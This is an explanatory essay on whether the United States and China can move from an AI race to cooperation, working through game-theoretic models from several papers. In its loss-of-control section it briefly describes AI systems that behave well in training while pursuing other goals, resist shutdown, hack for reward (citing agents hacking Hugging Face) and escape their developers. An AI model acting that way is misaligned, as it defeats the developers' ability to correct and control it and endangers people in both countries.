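# Whether rival states can move from conflict to cooperation on advanced AI

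## The rivalry over advanced AI and what cooperation would mean

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in the two countries build most of the world's most capable systems, and both governments treat that work as a source of economic and military strength. "Advanced AI" means AI at or beyond the present frontier. It includes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work a human can do, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Trump administration, however, now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.

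Each state can either race, by developing AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety, or practise restraint, by deliberately developing it more slowly or more safely. No higher government can impose restraint on both states, so any restraint has to come from their own choices.

### Why each wants to be first

Much of the pressure to race comes from first-mover advantage, which is what a state gains by reaching a capability before its rival rather than after it. AI systems already do part of the work of building better AI. If they came to do most of it, a small lead could grow quickly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews several writers, some of whom think that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate every other. American politicians have taken up the idea. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security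 Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

In 2017, China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA for *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. But wanting to lead in AI is not the same as racing to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that Beijing is in such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. This is weak evidence about what a government might be doing in private, and they limit their claim to China's public conduct.

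The advantage from AGI may also be smaller than the competing states suppose. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND Corporation collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker could not test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movement or other ways of delivering a warhead. A country far ahead in AI would be richer and better armed, but it still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI, so states can race for an advantage even if it is illusory.

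### The dangers they share

Racing endangers both countries even if one of them wins. The most far-reaching danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Developers train AI largely by rewarding the behaviour they want, which shapes what a system does but leaves them mostly unaware of why it does it. A system can therefore behave well in training while pursuing some other goal. If it were capable enough, it would have reason to resist correction, since being switched off would defeat almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues argue that current systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They do not consider catastrophe inevitable, but they argue that neither country would gain from the other's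 failure, because a superintelligent system that escaped its developers in one country would threaten people in both.

Fearon worries most about misuse by third parties. He thinks AGI could enable individuals and small groups to make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or to run campaigns that break down trust within a society. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the RAND collection, also expects AI to lower the barriers to cyberwarfare and biological weapons. Such groups could use tools built by companies in either country to attack the other.

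The rivalry could also lead to a war that neither government intended. Military AI shortens the time for decisions in a crisis. AI capability is also much harder to measure than numbers of missiles or aircraft, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win. Brundage warns that a state which believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel bound to strike first, even if it was wrong. Rendall and colleagues find a deliberate preventive war between two nuclear powers hard to imagine, at least while most policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think that could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also note that the two countries might fight anyway over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

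### A ladder of cooperation

Cooperation on these dangers could range from a conversation to a shared laboratory. Deeper cooperation generally requires a state to give up more freedom of action.

Talks are the least demanding form of cooperation. Washington and Beijing, for example, set up an AI dialogue in September 2026, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he expects the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Talks take officials' time and require a little candour. They can also embarrass a leader. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described contacts that went on while Trump rejected guardrails in public.

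Bessent said that the two countries were setting up a direct channel through which either could promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. To use it, a government has to admit a failure to its main rival while it is still unfolding, and the warning may reveal what its systems can do. The government also has to know about the incident, which depends on what private companies tell it.

On the third rung, parallel unilateral restraint, each state chooses to hold back and expects the other to do the same, but nobody checks. Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese foreign ministry's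 account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems (volny.centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how the rule would work in practice, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. This example concerns how armies use AI. Matching voluntary pauses in AI development would be on the same rung but require a far greater sacrifice, since each state would be slowing down without knowing whether its rival had done the same.

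Verified limits add a way for each state to check that the other is keeping the agreement. One example would be a cap on the most powerful AI systems, enforced by inspectors or monitoring equipment, though the two countries have agreed to nothing of the kind. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, explain that monitoring would require access to a state's military and commercial secrets, because civilian and military AI are closely intertwined and often work identically. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably allow superintelligence to run on widely available hardware in the long run, which would make any cap harder to police.

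Joint institutions are at the top of the ladder, such as an international agency that regulates superintelligence or a single international project with a monopoly on building it. The model is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union would not accept. A state that joined would hand over control of a technology it may regard as decisive. The steps need not be taken in order. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and they note that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

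### Four games

How far up the ladder two states will go depends partly on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, is a compact way to show this. Suppose the United States and China each choose once between racing and restraint, without knowing the other's choice. The tables below rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American number first.

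The simplest case is deadlock, in which each state would rather see both race than both hold back. Governments might have this preference if they thought the dangers were small.

| Deadlock | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

The predicted result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because the United States can improve its outcome from 2 to 4 by racing. If only the United States races, China can improve its outcome from 1 to 3 by racing too. Once both race, a state that stops alone falls from 3 to 1. Mutual racing is therefore the only equilibrium, and the two governments have nothing to negotiate, because both prefer it to mutual restraint.

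If the shared dangers are great enough, both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if each would still most like to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the better reply to either choice by the rival (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 1), so both states race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Trust does not solve this, because an American government certain of Chinese restraint would still do better by racing. A penalty for racing could solve it by changing the payoffs, though it is hard to find someone to impose one. If the numbers are treated as amounts and the penalty takes 2 from any state that races, racing yields 2 against a restrained rival and 0 against a racing one. Restraint yields 3 and 1, so both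 states restrain.

In a coordination game, often called the stag hunt, each state prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome, even racing while the other holds back. A government would rank the outcomes this way if it thought a race could end in disaster even for the winner.

| Coordination game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

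This game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and a state races only if it fears the other will. The worse it would be to restrain alone, the more confident a state must be that the other will restrain itself. If we treat the numbers above as amounts, the United States does better by restraining itself whenever it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is above one half. If restraining alone were worth −5 instead of 1, that chance would have to be above seven in eight. Each government needs good reason to believe the other will restrain itself, but cooperation doesn't require either to punish the other.

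The game of Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. In the AI version, the worst outcome for both states is that they both race, though each would still most like to race alone.

| Chicken | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| US races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Again there are two equilibria, and in each, one state races while the other gives way. A government can win this game by convincing its rival that it will never stop, which gives it a reason to vow publicly that it will win. If both governments make such vows and keep them, both get their worst result. Unlike in the coordination game, a state is more tempted to race the surer it is that its rival will hold back.

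Misjudging which game two rivals are in can lead to policies that backfire. Reassurance offered in a prisoner's dilemma invites the rival to take advantage, while sanctions and threats in a coordination game may confirm the fear that makes the other side race. Babic and Wong (2026) argue in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that the contest between the United States and China is closer to a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, because trade and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes would leave both better off. This is not enough to show that it is a stag hunt, since both sides would also gain from cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Babic and Wong define the game by whether AI is a good that people can share and that its owner can withhold, but the usual definition depends on how each government ranks the four possible outcomes of cooperating or racing. It remains unclear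 whether either government would still prefer to win alone, and the two may differ on this.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in a race even when both would prefer restraint. In "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. He thought the dilemma was most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and when other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

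AI clearly meets the second condition, because its civilian and military forms are so alike. Whether it meets the first is disputed. Some analysts expect AI to favour attackers, for instance through new biological weapons, while Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces. Bessent's remarks on his return from Shenzhen illustrate the dilemma. He called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese official could see the pursuit of that lead as a bid for supremacy and speed up China's own programme. Rendall and colleagues similarly fear that even if China is not racing now, American talk of a race could push it into one.

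### States are not single players

Each of the tables treats a country as one player with one ranking of outcomes, but the American government does not fit that description. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent has taken a harder line. Trump has acknowledged both views. He has also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, without giving details, and said he opposes global regulation of AI.

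Private companies also complicate cooperation, because they build most advanced AI and compete with one another for customers and investment. Brundage says that this commercial rivalry already leads firms to cut corners on safety. Companies also influence what their government believes about its rival. According to Rendall and colleagues, much of the lobbying behind the race narrative comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases in which groups that stood to gain from confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. The threat may still be real, but the lobbyists' interest in it is a reason to seek other evidence.

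Either country's government could therefore sincerely agree to restraint and still fail to deliver it if its companies kept racing each other. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe would include firms in the agreement, through a "cartel" of leading states and companies whose members keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI. They expect companies to join in order to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from valuable markets. A government can also pass laws that bind its own companies and punish those that break them, a power nobody has over the two states.

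## When shared danger outweighs the prize of being first

Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends largely on how the prize for winning compares with the danger racing creates. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model this comparison with four quantities in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and it gives the exact point at which one game becomes the other.

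### The switch between two games

As in the earlier games, each country chooses once. It can show restraint by developing at a baseline pace, or race by accelerating and putting less effort into reducing risk. Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one of the two countries will develop AGI, so restraint means building it more carefully rather than giving it up.

The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit A. The other receives B, which is normally smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and great-power war. This harm is easiest to think of as an average over good and bad outcomes, so a 3% chance of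 losing 100 makes c equal to 3.

The table gives the American payoff for each pair of choices, first as a formula and then with A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. The Chinese payoffs mirror the American ones.

| Outcome | American payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| Only the US races | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |
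| Only China races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Suppose China restrains itself. By racing, the United States raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its gain is that increase multiplied by the difference between A and B, so k = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 with these numbers. But racing also brings the cost c, which would not otherwise arise. Racing therefore raises the United States' payoff from 6 to 6.6 if c is 1, but lowers it to 4.6 if c is 3.

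If China races, the United States loses c whether or not it races too, so it does better by racing. It gains 1.6 by doing so, getting 5 instead of 3.4 if c is 1, and 3 instead of 1.4 if c is 3.

The game is thus a prisoner's dilemma when k is greater than c and a coordination game when c is greater than k. Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. Even if c were 1,000 and both governments strongly preferred mutual restraint, neither would have a reason to stop while the other raced.

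A smaller advantage from being first can also change the game. If the second country's benefit rose from 2 to 6, perhaps because the first had credibly promised to share the technology, k would fall to 0.8. A danger of c = 1 would then be enough to create a coordination game. Making racing less effective would have the same result. If the slower country's chance of winning rose from 30% to 40%, k would also fall to 0.8.

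### How much confidence restraint requires

The payoffs Abraham and colleagues give for the coordination game imply how sure a government must be that its rival will hold back, though they do not calculate this themselves. A state that races gains k whatever its rival does. It also loses c if its rival would have held back, since otherwise the danger exists anyway. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when q × c is greater than k, or q is greater than k/c.

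With k at 1.6 and c at 3, a government must be at least 53% sure that its rival will show restraint. If c is 10, it need only be 16% sure. If c is 1, the threshold is 160%, which is impossible to meet, so the game is the prisoner's dilemma again. As the danger grows, therefore, mutual restraint first becomes stable and then requires less trust.

Shared danger does not create trust between rival states. Abraham and colleagues conclude that aligned incentives do little unless the two states can share information and verify each other's actions. They also studied a version of their model in which the states choose repeatedly, so each can punish the other for racing.

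The model's conclusion that mutual racing is permanent depends on the assumption that one racing country creates all the danger and a second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could be false. Suppose the danger reduces each country's payoff by 1 when one country races but by 4 when both do. A country whose rival is racing now gets 3.4 by holding back and 2 by racing, while a country whose rival holds back still prefers to race (6.6 against 6). This is the game of Chicken, and mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium. Which assumption fits depends on the danger. A single escaped superintelligence could threaten everyone, however careful the other country had been, whereas a war caused by mutual fear is probably more likely if both are racing.

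### A model in which a state may pause alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in the unreviewed preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found conditions in which a state would stop racing to build superintelligence even if its rival did not. They assume that there is no catastrophe if the winner paused to make its system safe, but a 15% chance of one that ruins both states if the winner raced. A state that pauses may still beat one that races, so pausing lowers the risk somewhat whatever the rival does.

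Four variables determine what each state does:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead in computing power, research and resources.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is the harm of a catastrophe compared with the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1, because extinction may be far worse than victory is good.
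- Technological uncertainty, σ, is meant to capture doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Two of these labels are misleading. Somebody always wins in the equations, so σ measures how much the result depends on luck. When both states "pause", one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence. The model is therefore closer to slow and careful development than to the moratorium for which Roussel and colleagues present their results as a case. A government asked to give up superintelligence altogether would face a different choice from the one modelled.

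The four variables determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the coordination game above. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the trailing state races.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas show where the boundaries lie. For two equally capable states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, values from one of their charts, racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. This is worth the danger unless C is above about 1.6. Pausing against a racing rival cuts that chance from 50% to 18%, which is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. So the states are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher.

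Subversion requires a gap between the two states. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. The leader pauses even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The state behind is no less afraid of catastrophe, but it accepts the risk of racing because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize, W, falls from 1 to 0.7, the two boundaries for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A larger role for luck has a similar effect, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage. With σ at 0.2 and W back at 1, the boundaries are 0.8 and 2.2.

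The 15% figure is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5%. These surveys covered how AI might turn out in general, but the model's input is how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. If we replace 15% with 5%, the boundaries for equal states become 2.9 and 5.2. Trust then covers a much narrower range, partly because a state that takes less risk also gains less speed in this model.

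Human extinction could reasonably be considered nine times as bad as victory is good. Taken literally, the model implies that a government that accepted the 15% figure and feared extinction should already be willing to pause alone. Neither government has paused. They may think superintelligence is too distant to act on, or that the danger is much smaller than 15%, or they may not have thought about it in these terms.

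### Whether governments see the danger

In these models, a state's choices depend on the danger it perceives, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is growing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which more than 30,000 people signed. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined hundreds of researchers in calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. Reuters/Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. In the Future of Life Institute's own 2025 polling, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

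In October 2023, the Biden administration ordered AI developers to share the results of safety tests. In November, twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. Britain, the United States and others also set up institutes to study AI safety.

This is good evidence that concern about AI had become respectable by 2024, but much weaker evidence about what either government would now give up. The polls asked different questions, so they cannot show that worry increased from one to the next, and they covered Americans, not the Chinese public or leadership. American voters might eventually force a change of policy, but someone who tells a pollster that AI is dangerous may still want their country to build it first. American policy has also moved the other way since the Bletchley summit. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan with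 "Winning the Race" in its title, and in September 2026 Trump insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead, as Rendall and colleagues note.

Two of the seven people who wrote the paper work for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to look carefully at their selection of evidence, though not to reject their mathematics. The seven concede that competition still dominates. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a post from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the university where most of them work, they treat whether the conditions for a pause exist today as a separate question.

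### Whether the danger comes with the prize

In the models so far, the prize and the danger are separate quantities, so a government could believe in a huge prize and a small danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this combination makes little sense for superintelligence. They accept two premises of the case for racing: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care above all about their survival. If both are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous.

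War is the first danger they consider. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project coming would regard it as an existential threat and might attack data centres and chip factories, gambling that the fighting would stay limited. The racing state could feel safe from attack only if its rival did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know about the project or expected to win the race itself. But the argument for racing depends on states understanding what superintelligence could do, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If the rival expects to win, it must be close behind, so the racing state's own victory is far from assured.

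The second danger is loss of control. Gradual progress would probably not give anyone a decisive advantage, because other states could keep up or intervene. Such an advantage therefore depends on AI improving extremely fast, which would leave developers little time to replace methods of control that no longer worked. A system able to overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the state that built it.

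The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that the few people in charge of such a system could seize power at home. An American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States, especially if officials built the system quickly and in secret.

They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the coordination game. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If we give 2 to a state that races alone and 0 to one that restrains itself alone, as their description requires, restraint is the better choice for a government that is more than about 11% confident its rival will also show restraint.

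That low figure depends on the numbers they chose, and another example in the same paper gives a much higher one. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with its own survival would go ahead. Restraint would be the better choice only if the United States were more than 90% sure that China would not build superintelligence. Their three dangers show that racing could be disastrous, but not how much trust is needed to avoid a race.

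The danger to democracy is also a weaker restraint than the other two, because it threatens citizens, while the leaders who decide whether to race might gain power from it. It would presumably worry Beijing even less, since power there is already concentrated in Xi Jinping's hands.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They start from payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept and revise them in three steps. Only the order of the numbers in each row matters.

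| Stage of the argument | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that include misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. These dangers would remain even if developers solved the technical problem of making AI do what they intend. Laws and institutions would also have to adapt, which they cannot do as fast as engineers can train a new model. A race also makes the technical problem harder, because if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

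Yet this revision leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Each state still prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, so both race, and the result is worse for both than before. To escape the dilemma, states must come to see racing alone as less attractive. The RAND model had this effect because c also lowers a lone racer's payoff, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reduced that payoff at the first step for the same reason.

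At the second step, they reduce the value of being first for different reasons. The leader might need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal models, learn from their outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. If AI improved itself fast enough to create a huge lead, the leader might lose control of it and be unable to dominate anyone. After this revision, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint. Racing is still the cautious choice, because a state that races does better than one that holds back if its rival races, and no worse if its rival holds back.

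The third revision finally produces a coordination game by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. This is the most questionable step because the extra value comes partly from cooperation on safety and lower military tension, which assumes that the two states can do more than refrain from racing. If they held back separately and distrusted each other as much as before, mutual restraint might still be worth only 3.

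These analyses share authors, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among three separate groups. Dung also co-wrote the papers by Roussel and colleagues and by Rendall and colleagues, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the Rendall paper.

### The case for racing

Supporters of racing think losing would be intolerable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give those who had it complete dominance over those who did not, and that the survival of the free world was at stake. That year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Sam Altman of OpenAI has argued that democracies must reach AGI before authoritarian states do, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has described Chinese dominance in AI as the greatest risk of all. In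 August 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. *Please don't win the AI race*, an essay opposing this view, describes the underlying fear as one of handing Beijing control of the world order.

The RAND model can represent this position if one assumption is changed. Abraham and colleagues assume that the second country still benefits from AGI, but if coming second means subjugation, B should be negative. Changing B from 2 to −10 raises k from 1.6 to 4, so a danger of c = 3 no longer outweighs it and the two states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who holds this position can take the dangers of AI seriously and still conclude that their country must race.

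They also need to believe that the rival will race. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a moratorium on the grounds that China would. It cited Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that a pause by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Chinese government has decided to race, and Wu's plan shows only that at least one large Chinese company has the ambition and the money.

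Another argument is that slowing down might not reduce the danger much. Researchers may need to study very capable systems to learn how to control them, and may need the help of such systems to do it. If so, slower development would also slow progress on safety, and much of the danger would be unavoidable. Faster development would also bring economic growth and cures for diseases sooner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that frontier systems help safety research, but reply that knowing a system is unsafe is of little use to a state that cannot risk stopping.

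Others doubt that the danger is large. James Fearon, cited earlier on nuclear deterrence, asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. That is true, but it does not establish how probable the threat is. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Fearon's scepticism is not a case for racing, because he is just as doubtful about the prize.

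Anyone who argues for racing has to be very confident that superintelligence could do great harm to an enemy, but much less concerned that it could harm its makers. That is possible, but it needs a reason, such as a belief that superintelligence will be easy to control. The history of nuclear weapons shows the danger of considering only the prize. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that the atomic bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but that the arms race that followed led to the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even.

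The case for racing is strongest when the rival is certain to race whatever the other state does. Racing is then the best response in both the RAND model and Katzke and Futerman's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race then. They consider the situation unrealistic because a state is less likely to race if its rival holds back.

### When the two states judge the danger differently

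Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same information and draw the same conclusions from it. They list this as a limitation of the model, and it is an important one. Suppose the prize is unchanged, with k at 1.6, but Washington puts the shared cost at 3 and Beijing puts it at 1. Racing is then the better choice for Beijing whatever Washington does. Washington would prefer mutual restraint, but it races because it can see that Beijing will. Swapping the two governments gives the same result. Mutual restraint is stable only if both governments think the danger outweighs the gain from racing, so the outcome depends on the less worried one.

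A difference in how much each state values the prize has the same effect. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States is more focused on building frontier models and China on spreading their use through its economy, so China might care less about being first. If the difference between first and second place were worth 4 to China instead of 8, its gain from racing would be 0.8, and a danger of c = 1 would be enough for it to prefer mutual restraint. But the United States, with a gain of 1.6, would still race, and China would have to race too.

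In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a sufficiently frightened state can stop alone. If one of the two equal states from before sets C at 10 and the other sets it at 1, the first pauses and the second races. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%, because the paused state might still win and would do so safely. But the paused state's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%. Few governments would find that policy easy to defend at home.

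Restraint can fail even when both governments are equally worried, if neither knows that the other is. If both put the cost at 3, each must be at least 53% sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. But suppose each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other puts the cost at only 1 and would therefore certainly race. Each can then be at most 50% sure of the other's restraint, so both race and get a payoff of 3. They would both have held back and got 6 if they had known each other's estimates.

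A government that fears advanced AI has a reason to make its fear known. But its rival may doubt it, because a government that wanted to race would also benefit from persuading the other side to slow down.

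## How restraint can last when the game is repeated

Developing advanced AI takes years, so each government can watch what the other does and change its choice between racing and restraint. A state that races now may therefore provoke its rival into racing later. If both states expect that response to hurt them more than racing first would help them, restraint can last without trust or anyone to enforce it.

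### The threat of retaliation

Suppose two states play the earlier prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with its numbers treated as amounts. Both follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, in which each state holds back until either one races, and then races forever.

A state that cheats gains 1 in that round, because racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. It then loses 1 in every later round, because mutual racing is worth only 2. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how many later rounds the state can expect. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, it can expect nine more on average, so it gains 1 and loses 9. If the chance is 30%, it can expect less than half a round and does better by cheating. At 50%, it can expect one more round, so the gain and the loss are equal.

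This is a simple case of the folk theorem, which implies that players can keep cooperating in a game with no known end if they care enough about the future. The theorem shows only that lasting restraint is possible, and permanent mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

Restraint can last partly because neither state knows which round will be the last. If both knew that the tenth round was the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in it, because no punishment could follow. Each would then expect the other to race in the tenth round whatever it did in the ninth, so both would race in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation would never start.

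Grim trigger is also unforgiving. A false report that China had broken an agreement would end American restraint for good. Racing for a few rounds and then returning to restraint would do less damage after a mistake, but it would deter less.

### When AGI ends the game

Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI arrives only once, which the textbook game leaves out. A state that cheats and gets AGI in the same round has won before its rival can retaliate. Abraham and colleagues' repeated model adds this possibility to the one-shot game from the previous section.

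In each round, each country chooses restraint or racing. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they play again. Each country meanwhile earns an interim return from ordinary progress in AI, which is C if both show restraint, D if both race, and F for a country that races alone. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives and the game ends with the payoffs from the one-shot game, where k is the expected gain from racing to be first and c is the harm both countries suffer if either races.

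Under grim trigger, restraint holds when:

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)k + p(F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by cheating. Once one country has cheated, both race until AGI arrives, so the harm c is certain to follow. Both also get D instead of C in each round until then, and the expected number of such rounds is p/(1 − p). The right side is what the cheating country gains. If AGI arrives in the round of cheating, that country has a better chance of being first, which is worth k. If AGI does not arrive, it gets one round of F before retaliation reduces its return to D.

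In this example, k = 1.6 and c = 1, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and C = 1, D = 0.8 and F = 3.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of rounds until AGI | 10 | 2 |
| Cost of cheating | 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 | 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 |
| Gain from cheating | 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 2.2 = 2.14 | 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.9 |
| Result | Restraint holds | Restraint fails |

The result changes when p is about 0.85, which puts AGI six or seven rounds away on average. If a round is a year, two governments that expected AGI in ten years could keep an agreement they would break if they expected it in two. This is one reason cooperation may become harder as AGI approaches. Greater danger can offset this, however. If c were 2 instead of 1, restraint would hold even at p = 0.5, by 2.2 to 1.9.

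This result depends on retaliation. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which each country chooses a policy at the start and keeps it until AGI arrives, so neither can retaliate. A country that races against a restrained rival then gets 3 instead of 1 in every round, and restraint fails at both values of p.

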